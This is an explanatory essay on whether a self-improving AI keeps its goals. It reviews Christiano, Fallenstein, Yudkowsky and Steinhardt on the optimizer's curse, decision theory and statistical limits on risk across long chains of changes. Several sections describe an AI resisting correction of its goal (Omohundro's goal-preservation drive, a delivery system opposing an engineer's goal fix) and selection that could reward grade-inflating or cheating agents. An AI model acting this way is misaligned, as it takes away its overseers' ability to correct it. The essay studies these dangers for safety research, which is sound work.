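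A human-level AI might forgo self-improvement entirely. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has much the same reasons as people to fear a more capable system, even an improved version of itself. He therefore expects AIs that could improve themselves to hold back. But he allows that some AIs might solve alignment and improve themselves without risk, and that others might not be capable enough to see the danger. An AI that cannot see the danger is the worrying case, and Christiano's premise about estimation rules it out only if people would see the danger themselves.

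### Assuming that A already has our goals

The premise that A has our goals assumes that someone has solved alignment, which many researchers consider the hardest part of AI safety. Christiano can assume this without circularity because he is not arguing that self-improving AI will be safe. He claims only that if developers have an aligned AI that estimates as well as they do, self-improvement does not give them a further problem to solve. If they don't have one, they are in trouble whether or not their AI modifies itself.

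A commenter, apparently Christiano, takes this position in a reply under Fallenstein's 2014 post. The commenter agrees with Yudkowsky that the main difficulty is making an AI that really pursues the intended goals, but doubts that research on stable self-modification helps much with that.

The conditional reading is sound, but it depends on a stronger form of alignment than it may seem to. Suppose the delivery system's goal is for the stock database to show every clinic as full. The present planner can only send vans, so the database matches the shelves, and the operators have good reason to call the system aligned. The system then considers a successor that can also edit the database, correctly predicts that it will produce perfect records, and approves it. The clinics run out of medicine, even though the system's estimate was accurate and its goal did not change.

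By the strict definition, this system was never aligned, so the example does not refute Christiano, but it shows that developers can't establish his first premise by watching how A behaves with its current powers. A's goals have to match theirs in every situation a successor might bring about, including ones that neither A nor its developers have met. Self-improvement makes this requirement harder to check, even if it adds no new requirement.

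### Estimating the value of a successor

The third premise treats the value of a successor as one more quantity to estimate. A can estimate how well a smarter B will do without predicting each of B's actions, so the premise does not conflict with Vingean reflection, in which A cannot predict what B will do. *Reflective Bayesianism*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of factoring large numbers. Someone who does not know the prime factors of a number can justifiably trust an accurate factoring program to find them and prefer its answer to their own guess.

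A more practical difficulty arises when A chooses among many candidates. Suppose the delivery system writes thirty new planners and tests each one to estimate how many more stock-outs it would prevent per year than the present planner. The test errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 stock-outs. Suppose also that all thirty are exactly as good as the present planner. The thirty estimates will average about zero, but the highest will be about +20, because the system has picked the planner that its test overrated most. With only three candidates, the highest estimate would average +8.5.

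Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than they first reported. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, according to their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). They had originally published 0.22 because of a simulation error.

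#### When the curse changes the decision

A decision-maker who expects too much from an option may well have picked the best one available, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If the thirty planners' true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10, the planner with the highest estimated gain will have an estimate of about 29 and a true gain of about 14 on average, so the system should still choose it.

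*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the gap when a system picks the best-measured of K proposed changes to itself. If the system tests them on fresh tasks, the expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example, half of the variance is real, σ is about 14.1 and κ is about 2.04, so the overstatement is 0.5 × 14.1 × 2.04, or about 14 stock-outs.

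The error does more damage when the system can also keep its present planner, whose performance is already known. Suppose most proposed changes are harmful, as often happens with a program that already works well, and one of them would cause 10 extra stock-outs a year. With the same test error as before, that change will look like an improvement about one time in six, and when it does, it will appear to prevent about 5 stock-outs a year on average. A system that accepts every measured improvement would then adopt a worse planner and record the change as an improvement.

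#### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one already knows about such options. Muehlhauser (2011) recommends the same remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose the delivery system knows that proposed changes cause 10 more stock-outs on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that its test error also has a standard deviation of 10. A new planner then tests as having 8 fewer stock-outs than the old one. Because the test and the background knowledge are equally informative, the best estimate of the gain is halfway between −10 and +8, or −1, so the system should keep its old planner.

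The curse therefore does not refute Christiano's argument. A has to estimate how good B will be given everything A knows, including that it chose B for its high score. A competent statistician allows for this selection, so an agent that estimates as well as we do should too.

A would still need some way to know what proposed changes are usually like. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdrew his earlier claim that reasoning by Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, solves the problem. The rule corrects the estimates only if the starting assumptions are good enough, and nothing guarantees that they are. Demski thought it more promising to require calibrated learning, because a calibrated agent cannot keep accepting high estimates after often seeing them turn out too high. This helps with the hundredth small change to a planner, but much less with extreme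 cases the agent has rarely met, such as a successor more capable than any previous system.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a process repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent and kept the versions with the best grades. The improvements showed no sign of exploiting the grade, although such selection could have favoured agents that inflate their grades. Later versions also cheated less often when writing fast code for graphics chips, a kind of task the selection had not used. This is encouraging evidence about the agents that selection produces, but an honest agent can still have an inflated score.

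*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to control false selections by comparing old and new systems on fresh tests and making a separately justified allowance for differences between the tests and real use. A must again use its judgment to set the size of that allowance, and its estimate of B can be no better than that judgment.

### Self-trust as evidence from a track record

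Everything so far assumes that A has reason to rely on its own estimates. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, an early forum post, shows why this is not trivial. An AI that makes decisions with a deduction engine considers saving energy by replacing it with a program that evaluates statements at random. To reject the replacement, the AI needs some reason to think that its deductions are worth more than random answers, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that the engine is sound. One commenter argued that the engine could simply deduce that random decisions would turn out worse. The post's author replied that this assumes the engine's deductions about consequences are true.

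Christiano answers that people trust themselves, as far as they do, because they have seen their judgments turn out well, not because they have a built-in axiom that their beliefs are true. The delivery system could do the same by checking the thousand times it was 90% sure that a clinic would stay in stock. If about 900 of those forecasts were right, the system has good reason to keep its forecasting method and doesn't need a soundness proof.

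The record has to be produced independently of the method it supports. If the system compared its forecasts with its own later estimates of the stock, made by the same method, the two would agree closely even if both were wrong, so someone has to count the boxes on the shelves. The system still has to use its own judgment to interpret the count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a related puzzle, in which people who doubt their own judgment have to rely on that same judgment in doubting it.

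#### Wise peers

Christiano thought an agent should treat its own judgments much like those of wise peers, as evidence that may be strong but that new considerations can overturn. Philosophers distinguish several degrees of such trust. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga explains that treating an adviser as a guru roughly means believing what one expects she would believe if she also had one's own extra evidence. Treating her as a peer means giving her conclusions the same weight as one's own.

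Before putting its successor B in charge, A has to trust B's goals as well as its beliefs. If B knows everything A knows and reasons better, it seems A should defer to B on questions of fact. But B could have those advantages and still pursue goals that A doesn't share.

Treating beliefs as evidence also makes some self-referential sentences less troublesome. Christiano's example is the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Suppose X refers to the probability the agent assigns at noon. Just after noon, the agent learns that it assigned 49%, so it concludes that X is true. This new belief is consistent with X, because X is only about the probability at noon.

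Christiano compares this with learning "I assign Y a probability of 49%; also Y". Suppose Y is "the road has flooded". An agent that thought this 49% likely and then learns that the road has flooded should discard its estimate, not average it with the news, even if it was right to trust the estimate until then. In the case of X, the earlier estimate is itself the news. An agent that had to believe whatever it had previously concluded could not discard its estimate in this way.

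#### What the account leaves unexplained

Christiano said it was still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, what exactly it then knows, and what formal framework could represent this knowledge. He also wanted to understand how the output of a reasoning process can be evidence. If a program reports that a large number is prime, most people become more confident that it is, even though the number was prime or not all along. He wanted an explanation in which the agent deduces that the output is evidence, rather than assuming it as an axiom or generalizing from past cases. Logical induction, published two years later, is a partial answer because it shows how a reasoner's probabilities can come to follow those of its later self.

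Christiano thought these were questions about reasoning in general and needed different techniques from MIRI's. He saw little promise in methods for "licensing" successors unless those methods improved an agent's actual predictions. That is a fair test, but a track record is hard to use in the case that matters most, judging a new and more capable successor. The successor has no record yet, and A's record of forecasting stock is weak evidence of its ability to judge other planners. People also have hardly any record of judging minds more capable than their own.

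### Whether "as good as ours" is good enough

Fallenstein questioned whether human judgment, the standard in Christiano's second premise, is good enough for the task. In an online discussion, she asked Steinhardt to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself (a computer program that reproduces the workings of his brain) trying to make itself superintelligent while keeping his values. It goes through billions of mostly small changes, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

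Fallenstein expected one of two results. The emulation might fail, either by ending up with very different values or by ceasing to work. Or it might think hard about how much confidence each change needs, find that ordinary reasoning without formal proof can't provide it, and never make most of the changes. She said she would worry less about the Löbian obstacle if someone made a convincing case that the emulation would succeed using ordinary reasoning.

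Steinhardt did not try to make that case. He thought the example missed their main disagreement. In his view, MIRI had offered no concrete case of the obstacle affecting a realistic system, and his experience with program verification suggested it would not. Fallenstein then asked whether he thought human reasoning makes it likely that some similar kind of reasoning can safely modify itself, even if human reasoning can't. He said this was essentially right, with some hedges. She could imagine such a method but did not expect AI researchers to find it by accident.

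Steinhardt's answer reasonably defends his own position, but it does not support Christiano's second premise. If safe self-modification requires something better than human reasoning, an agent that only matches human reasoning may be unable to do it.

Another participant in the discussion argued that people's everyday success at predicting themselves is weak evidence that a human-level reasoner would judge its successors correctly. Someone who misjudges how they will behave at a party can still be right about themselves on the whole, but an agent that misjudges a change to its own decision-making carries the mistake into every later situation.

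Only one of Fallenstein's two outcomes is a counterexample to Christiano's argument. If the emulation recognizes the limits of its judgment and stops, it makes the trade that his corollary predicts. The counterexample is the emulation that keeps making changes and loses its values because it overestimates its own reliability. Fallenstein could see this danger using ordinary human reasoning, so an agent that reasons as well as she does should see it too. An agent also needs more confidence in each change when it makes more of them, and the emulation makes far more than Christiano expected.

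#### Human-level on every question

When Fallenstein replied to Christiano's post, her remaining doubt was whether anyone could know that a real AI met his conditions. Yudkowsky had suggested a test: the AI would prove fifty interesting theorems, and leading mathematicians would spend a month reviewing them. If they found the work correct and insightful, he expected the AI's reasoning to remain sound through an intelligence explosion, though the AI would not necessarily serve human goals.

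Fallenstein objected that theorems would not test everything the AI has to do. The AI might discover that its goals are written in basic concepts that do not fit the world. It might also make a philosophical mistake that is too rare to turn up in testing, or one that only a smarter successor's ideas would prompt. According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky shifted his view significantly.

One could object that the same doubts apply to any clever person. Fallenstein answered that natural selection is better than human engineers at making robust things, and pointed to animals that manage to live in cities. People may cope with strange problems because evolution selected them for robustness, and an AI could be equally intelligent without being robust. In what is apparently his reply, Christiano treats all this as part of making good predictions about the world, including predictions about the AIs one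 runs. He grants that a system might predict well in some contexts and badly in others, but thinks this is not especially likely and that the usual techniques could prevent it.

The argument depends largely on the premise that A estimates "any particular quantity" as well as we do. If this is true, A judges new AI designs as well as we do, and Fallenstein's worry cannot arise. But an AI might surpass every mathematician and still be worse than an ordinary engineer at noticing that a new design has the wrong goal. Most people would call such an AI human-level or better, even though it would not satisfy the premise.

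Where A does satisfy the premise, the argument is strongest as a comparison between A and its developers. If A has their goals and judges every relevant question as well as they do, they gain little beyond a second opinion by choosing its successor themselves. The argument does not show that either would choose well. We could not have predicted an error that A shares with all of us, so A can meet Christiano's standard and still approve a successor that turns out to have the wrong goal.

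## Which flaws an AI would correct and which it would pass on

An AI can also have flaws that its developers would recognize at once but that seem sensible to the AI. An AI's designers decide, at least implicitly, which kinds of reasoning it accepts as valid. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* considers what would happen if they left one out. The AI would regard that kind of reasoning as an error, so it would design a successor that also rejected it, and the successor would do the same. The result could be a system that reasons well about the world but cannot reason about its own behaviour.

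Christiano was sceptical, arguing that an AI that wants accurate predictions will provisionally accept whatever patterns of reasoning produce them, whether those are laws of arithmetic or laws of nature. He thought people had probably acquired their own rules this way, since they have debated the rules of logic and revised them to fit the facts. In 1902, for example, Bertrand Russell pointed out that a basic law in Gottlob Frege's system of logic led to a contradiction, and logicians set about replacing it. Evolution may have built some rules into the human brain, but it too would have done so without reasoning logically.

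### Rules that an AI could learn by checking

Suppose the delivery system lacks the rule that the order of multiplication does not matter. After calculating that 12 crates of 30 boxes hold 360 boxes, it has to calculate separately that 30 crates of 12 also hold 360. Once it has tried a few thousand pairs of numbers and found the same agreement every time, it has good reason to expect the next pair to agree. A planner that used the rule would make the same forecasts in less time, so the system would have reason to give its successor the rule. It might treat the rule as a very reliable regularity rather than a law, but this would hardly affect its deliveries.

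Suppose the system has the rules of arithmetic but does not treat its own conclusions as evidence, so it learns nothing when a later version of itself approves a schedule. It can learn part of what it is missing from its track record, which is also how Christiano thought people come to trust themselves. It can also run a modified copy beside the original for a month and compare the results. Christiano's reply therefore applies to much of an AI's reasoning about itself.

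Demski and colleagues, whose tiling theorems set limits on the changes an agent can make to itself, point out that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. A month's trial of a new planner shows how it behaves in that month. To predict how it will behave in later years, the system needs a way to reason from the trial to later situations. If the designers left out that kind of reasoning, a longer trial will not supply it.

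An AI might also choose its successor before it is good enough to find its own mistake. A commenter under *Advanced agent properties* on Arbital (a website of explanatory articles, many by Yudkowsky), apparently Christiano, observed that Yudkowsky often describes safety problems as hardest for agents that are not yet "epistemically efficient". People can still predict the direction of some of these agents' errors. The commenter suspected that developers would have to work out how a system learns to treat a pattern of reasoning as evidence before they could build a human-level reasoner. That seems likely for reasoning in general, since a system without this ability would do badly at most things. It is less clear that developers would first have to fix a gap that shows up only when the system judges a new design.

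Even a very capable AI can use predictive success to choose between two ways of thinking only if they lead to different predictions. Predictive success cannot correct a flaw in how the AI uses its predictions, such as a wrong goal.

### Why a wrong goal persists

Suppose the delivery system's goal is to complete as many deliveries as possible, and an engineer proposes replacing that goal with keeping clinics in stock. The system correctly forecasts that the change would reduce deliveries from 1,200 a month to 900 and stock-outs from 40 to 5. But it judges the change by its current goal, so it opposes the change because it would make 300 fewer deliveries a month. A more capable version would forecast the effects more precisely and reach the same conclusion.

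The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which should resist a change of goal that would lead it to play less. The machine does not have to care about its goal as such to resist the change, because a future version with the same goal will play more chess. Goal preservation is therefore instrumental, a means to the agent's other goals.

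An AI would sometimes have reason to change its own goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a system whose goal is for its own stored utility function to have the value zero, which it could achieve only by overwriting that function. A system short of memory might delete parts of a long utility function that it never expects to use. In a more practical case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a real desire to retaliate, even when doing so would harm it, and reveal this to possible attackers to deter them. But in all these cases the agent changes its goal because the change serves its present goal, so they give no reason to expect a wrong goal to turn into the right one.

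Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that compares possible changes by their effect on a definite goal. He acknowledged that the first systems' goals might be buried in complicated code, and expected these systems to want to make their goals explicit so that later versions would serve the same goals. Making a goal explicit could itself entrench a mistake. If the delivery system has always sent vans to clinics that were running low, its past behaviour fits both "make deliveries" and "keep clinics in stock". Skill at forecasting would not help it decide which one to write down, and its successors would protect whichever it chose.

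Yudkowsky called a feature of an AI a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if it could have been set in several ways and an AI that started with any one setting would want to keep it. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees that he would then kill people, which he does not want. A machine that wants only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, for a similar reason. But Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to overcome flaws such as trouble with general relativity, losing to people at poker, or crashing at the sight of a dolphin, without anyone working on them specifically.

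A capable AI would probably learn what people value, just as it would learn physics. But the paperclip machine could know exactly what people value and still have no reason to act on it, so developers have to choose the AI's goals themselves.

### Decision theory as a case in between

A decision theory is a rule for choosing actions based on what an agent believes and wants. Two agents with the same beliefs and goal can choose differently if they use different rules. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the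 agent would take only that box.

Causal decision theory compares actions by what they would cause. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. It leaves with $11,000 on average (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000), while an agent that takes one box leaves with $990,000. The agent can calculate both averages correctly, so better forecasting will not change its choice.

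An AI that uses causal decision theory will choose to change itself if it gets the chance early enough. Suppose it learns at seven o'clock that the predictor will examine its code at eight. Rewriting itself now to take one box would cause the predictor to expect this and fill the box. The rewrite is worth $979,000 on average, so causal decision theory recommends it. So far this looks like a flaw that an AI would correct on its own.

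#### What the agent keeps

The result depends on when the predictor got her information. If another predictor copied the agent's code at six, rewriting the agent at seven cannot affect that prediction. The agent still expects to gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes in that case, so it writes a new version that takes both boxes when the prediction is based on code from before seven o'clock, and one box when it is based on later code. Decision theorists in Yudkowsky's circle call the new version "Son of CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that any further agents it creates keep the same cut-off, so the original flaw survives for predictions made from the old code.

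*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses this result to answer the suggestion that developers could leave decision theory to the AI. In its example, a researcher obtains the original code of a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that would cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

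If the AI made sure that it would never pay, and the researcher could foresee this from the original code, there would be no virus. But an AI that started with causal decision theory would reason that the researcher's prediction depends on what the copied code would do, which the AI can't affect by rewriting itself. If the copy would commit itself to refusing, the AI is already safe. If it wouldn't, the virus is coming anyway, and the AI would rather be free to pay $100 million than lose $150 million. The AI therefore leaves itself as it is. The researcher predicts this from the old code, releases the virus and collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein add that an AI certain that the copy would not commit itself would pay $49 million to stop anyone from rewriting the AI to refuse.

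An accurate predictor with a copy of one's mind is more plausible for a program than for a person, because developers have their AI's original code. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that a predictor who is right 90% of the time can create the same problem. The example still does not show how often this would happen or how much a practical AI, which would not follow causal decision theory exactly, would lose.

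#### Whether this is a flaw at all

Some philosophers would deny that the AI has made a mistake. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent should stop using causal decision theory for future problems but keep using it for those already under way. On this view, Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision method rational only if it recommends its own continued use. The two sides can agree on how much money the agent will win, so no experiment can settle their disagreement.

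Decision theory also contains many questions that have correct answers. DTBench, a test that Redwood Research created for AI models, includes both kinds. Epoch AI, a research group that reports the results, counts 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, which have no correct answer. A more capable AI should do better on the 407, but there is much less reason to expect its attitudes on the other 130 to move towards the ones its developers would choose.

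Evidence from current models is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in early 2026 in which seven leading models all took one box. The post also cites a 2024 study by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, in which more capable models were more likely to one-box. Capable reasoners may converge on the better answer, but the post also suggests that the models may have picked up one-boxing from their training text, much of which comes from people who favour it.

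Training can also push the other way. In an experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Kimi K2.6 repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a copy of itself. Each side got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if neither did. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point and the other got 2. Training scored each of 16 answers against the other 15 and reinforced those that did better than average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperating answer averages about −0.07 points and each defecting one about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though every answer would score more if all 16 cooperated than if all 16 defected.

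Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the copy's, to causal decision theory, and only two switched the other way. The experimenters chose an artificial set-up to show the effect cheaply, and thought companies were very unlikely to train their models on this exact game. But the result shows that developers can change a model's decision theory without meaning to. If the model helps train its successor, it might pass the change on, as models have passed on other traits in experiments.

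### When the right goal would correct the rest

Developers might not need to settle decision theory themselves if they get the AI's goal right. In the comments on Arbital, someone who appears to be Christiano agreed that flaws of this kind won't correct themselves, but suggested building an AI that defers to what people would decide after reflection. If such an AI concluded that its developers would, on reflection, prefer a different decision theory, it would have a reason to switch, even if its current theory had no flaws by its own standards.

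The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that this might only move the problem into the AI's model of people. The example was a developer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny probability of it outweighs every ordinary consideration. An AI trained to predict what people approve of might learn a simple rule, such as adding up benefits weighted by probability, that fits every case in training but would fail once the AI was powerful enough to meet the strange cases. Christiano replied that he was just as comfortable with his proposal for existing machine-learning systems. Deference seems more promising than asking developers to find the correct decision theory in advance, but it works only if the AI really has the goal of deferring and models people well enough to do it.

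Christiano's prediction that stable self-improvement will be solved on the way to human-level AI is therefore most convincing for rules of reasoning, especially those whose results an AI can check. It is weaker for decision theory, where an AI may correct only part of a flaw, and weakest for goals. His argument allows for the weakness on goals, because it assumes an AI that already has our goals.

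Stability is dangerous in an AI with the wrong goal. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that a process that revises values until they are stable will stay at the first stable set it reaches, and that errors along the way can make it stop too soon. For instance, someone trying to reconcile preserving cultures with individual freedom could make the task much easier by giving up one of them. The result would be consistent, so there would be no reason to revise it further. Likewise, a perfect method for preserving goals would keep the delivery system counting deliveries and make it harder for the operators to get the clinics restocked.

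## How reliable each change must be in a long chain

Suppose the delivery system has the right goal and judges its successors about as well as people would. It may still replace its planner many times, and a small chance of losing the goal at each replacement can add up to a large one. If that chance is p at every change, and what happened at earlier changes makes no difference to it, the chance that the goal survives n changes is

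(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each change has a 1% chance of losing the goal, the goal survives ten changes about 90% of the time, a hundred changes about 37% of the time, and a thousand changes about four times in 100,000. To keep the overall chance of success at 99%, the risk per change has to be about 1% divided by the number of changes. That is about one in 1,000 for ten changes and about one in 100 billion for a billion changes.

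The formula assumes that every change is equally risky, that the risks are independent, and that a lost goal never comes back. Critics of MIRI's argument disputed the first two assumptions and the size of n.

### The case for proof

Fallenstein cited a risk of one in 100 billion when she explained to MIRI why she expected a safe self-improving AI to use something like formal proof. She said a risk that low would be sufficient but not strictly necessary.

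Ordinary testing cannot establish such a figure. If N trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/N, so a single change would need about 300 billion trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter. Fallenstein wanted to know whether a change made early on would still have the intended results after the AI had become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having resources on that scale, so she wanted formally verified proof.

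Fallenstein proposed proving that a program would behave correctly on an ideal computer, then using error correction and ordinary probabilities to deal with the real one. She did not think that proof would make a physical machine certain to work, since a cosmic ray can always hit a transistor. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly, partly because people have to specify exactly what a complicated system is supposed to do. Fallenstein expected future AIs to find this much easier, and thought one could build an AI whose intuitions about why code works would translate readily into formal proofs.

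She also allowed an exception. An AI might rely on experience when it changes its image-processing code, because it can recover from a mistake there, but not when it changes the code that checks whether later versions keep the same goal. The arithmetic is then less severe, because n counts only the changes that could make the AI permanently lose its goal. If 5,000 of a billion changes could do this, each could carry a risk of one in 500,000.

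Yudkowsky, whom LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists as the author of the post announcing the 2013 draft, made a more careful argument that does not depend on a particular number of changes. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he asked that the total chance of catastrophe have no "significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification". One can express this by adding a shared risk c to the formula:

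chance of success = (1 − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ.

Let c be the chance that a single mistake, such as a false axiom, undermines the whole chain, and let p be the independent risk of failure at each change. If c is 1% and p is zero, the chance of success is 99% however long the chain is. If p is instead one in a million, the goal has practically no chance of surviving a billion changes. Yudkowsky could therefore accept some doubt about the axioms, but not even a tiny independent risk at each change.

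Yudkowsky also thought average scores on test problems were the wrong evidence for changes to code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. A new planner might do slightly better than the old one on ordinary days but empty every clinic in one situation in a million, and that rare disaster would hardly affect its average score. He limited his claim to certain kinds of change at certain stages of development, especially early changes that take place inside the predictable environment of a computer chip. This limited argument is hard to fault, but it leaves open whether proof is the only way to keep p close to zero.

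### Risks that fall quickly enough

One critic pointed out in an online discussion that not every change needs to have a tiny risk of failure if later changes are much safer than earlier ones. Suppose the risk is 1% at the first change, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of these risks, which is about 1.1% even if the chain goes on forever.

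The risk per change has to fall quickly. If it is 1% at the first change, half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit. The chance of at least one failure reaches 19% by the billionth change, and an endless chain is certain to fail. If the risk instead falls with the square of the change's number (1%, then a quarter of 1%, then a ninth of 1%), the chance of at least one failure stays below 1.7% however long the chain is.

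Someone defending MIRI's research asked why the risks would fall. People or less capable AIs could perhaps solve many problems for the self-modifying AI between changes, but the defender thought it implausible that there would be that much help or that much time. The critic replied that the Chinese economy stagnated for a long time but now grows fairly reliably, and expected an AI's goal to become more stable in a similar way. This comparison is weak because a government can see from each year's figures that growth has slowed, whereas an AI's goal might change without any figure showing it.

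Developers can do better by demanding more evidence for each successive change, so that the risk of wrongly adopting each one falls. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The developers choose the total risk they will accept, δ, and allow the kth proposed change a risk of δ/[k(k + 1)]. If δ is 5%, the first proposal gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8% and the tenth about 0.05%. These allowances add up to 5% over an endless series, so the chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

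One of their simulations shows how errors accumulate without such a budget. A program spent 40 rounds adjusting a method of numerical integration and adopted any new setting that looked better on eight sample tasks. At one required accuracy, it adopted at least one setting that was no better than the old one in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Wu and colleagues count a change that makes no difference as an error, so some of these changes did no harm.

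### Martingales

Steinhardt's alternative to proof was the martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. He was interested in processes where, as he put it, each step towards failure is balanced by a step away from it. Fallenstein worked out what such a process could guarantee for an AI.

Let Xₜ be the quality of the AI after t changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which there is no return. Suppose that no change lowers the expected quality. Then:

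1. The expected quality at any later time T is at least Xₜ.
2. Quality never exceeds 1, so the expected quality at T is at most the chance that quality is still above zero.
3. So the chance that quality is still above zero at T is at least Xₜ.
4. Quality that has reached zero stays there, so being above zero at T means never having reached zero before T.
5. This holds for every T, so the chance of never reaching zero is at least Xₜ.

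An AI that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, even if every change involves some risk. Fallenstein illustrated this with a civilization that wants to survive forever and whose quality is the share of the universe's resources it controls. Steinhardt added that a process whose expected value never falls is called a submartingale. A supermartingale, the term he had mentioned first, has an expected value that never rises, so it would measure danger instead of quality.

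The condition is stricter than it looks because it limits the total risk across all changes. Suppose an AI with quality 0.99 considers a change with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. To keep expected quality from falling, success must raise quality to at least 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. Quality cannot exceed 1, so the next change can carry a risk of at most about 0.5%, and the total risk cannot exceed 1%. The martingale condition therefore requires risks to fall, but it lets the AI take a larger risk early on if success would raise its quality enough to compensate.

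#### Whether this only restates the problem

Fallenstein objected that the proposal seemed to restate the shared goal of a positive chance that no failure ever happens, without explaining what quality should measure or how to stop it falling. Steinhardt granted that it might be a rephrasing, but thought a good rephrasing could suggest methods. For example, an AI might take a risk only when it expected to learn enough to reduce its later risks in return. He imagined a single function that combined the danger to humanity with information about the world and what people want. The AI would refuse any action it expected to worsen this function, using probabilities its designers had reason to think well calibrated.

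Another participant asked where the basic guarantees would come from, because statistical tests usually assume that the cases tested are like future cases, and every shift to a new kind of situation breaks that assumption. Steinhardt replied that not all statistical tests require identical and independent cases.

#### How much evidence a long chain requires

Wu and colleagues make Steinhardt's idea more concrete by using a supermartingale to decide whether a new version should replace an old one. Their test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, on each test task, bets half of the money that the new version will beat the old one. If the new version is no better, the gambler's expected wealth never rises, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $W is at most 1/W. Developers who accept a 2.5% risk of adopting a version that is no better can therefore adopt the new version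 once the gambler has $40.

Each win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, so ten wins in a row are enough for the first proposed change. With a total risk budget of 5%, the billionth change is allowed a risk of only one in 20 billion billion, but 110 wins in a row are enough for it. In practice some tasks are draws or losses, so both changes would need more tests. The evidence required still grows much more slowly than the chain, because the gambler's wealth compounds.

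The 110 wins don't conflict with the 300 billion trials that Fallenstein's figure would require, because the two tests measure different things. The wins show that the new planner is better on average, but they would probably not reveal that it empties every clinic in one situation in a million. No betting scheme can make up for cases that never occur in the tests. Yudkowsky's complaint about average scores therefore stands, although Steinhardt was right that a long chain of uncertain steps can have a limited total risk.

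The guarantee also depends on a fixed score, test cases drawn fairly from the situations that matter, and an evaluator that the system cannot rewrite. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a change to the evaluator needs a separate argument. As with Amin's fixed kernel, someone still has to express the AI's goal in a form the evaluator can check.

#### Counting the share of bad changes instead

Requiring a system to avoid even a single error may be too strict for ordinary software. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of harmful changes among those a system accepts. They tested their method on AI agents that rewrote their own prompts, tools and working procedures for question answering and programming. When the agents accepted every change that raised the measured score, 45.59% of the accepted changes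 on average made them worse. The new method reduced this to 2.78%, and the agents finished with higher scores than under stricter statistical rules, which can block useful changes.

This standard is sensible when a later change can repair the damage from an earlier one, but not when the system has to keep its goal. If 2.78% of a thousand accepted changes are harmful, the system has accepted about 28 harmful changes, and one may be enough to replace the goal.

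The method can also allow a small loss at each change, and these losses can add up. If every accepted planner were half a percentage point worse than the last, forty changes would add up to a loss of 20 points, even though no single change counted as a failure. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction models, in which statisticians call this bio-creep. An AI's goal might drift in the same way, and the simple formula would not capture this because it treats every change as either a complete success or a complete failure.

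### Failures with a common cause

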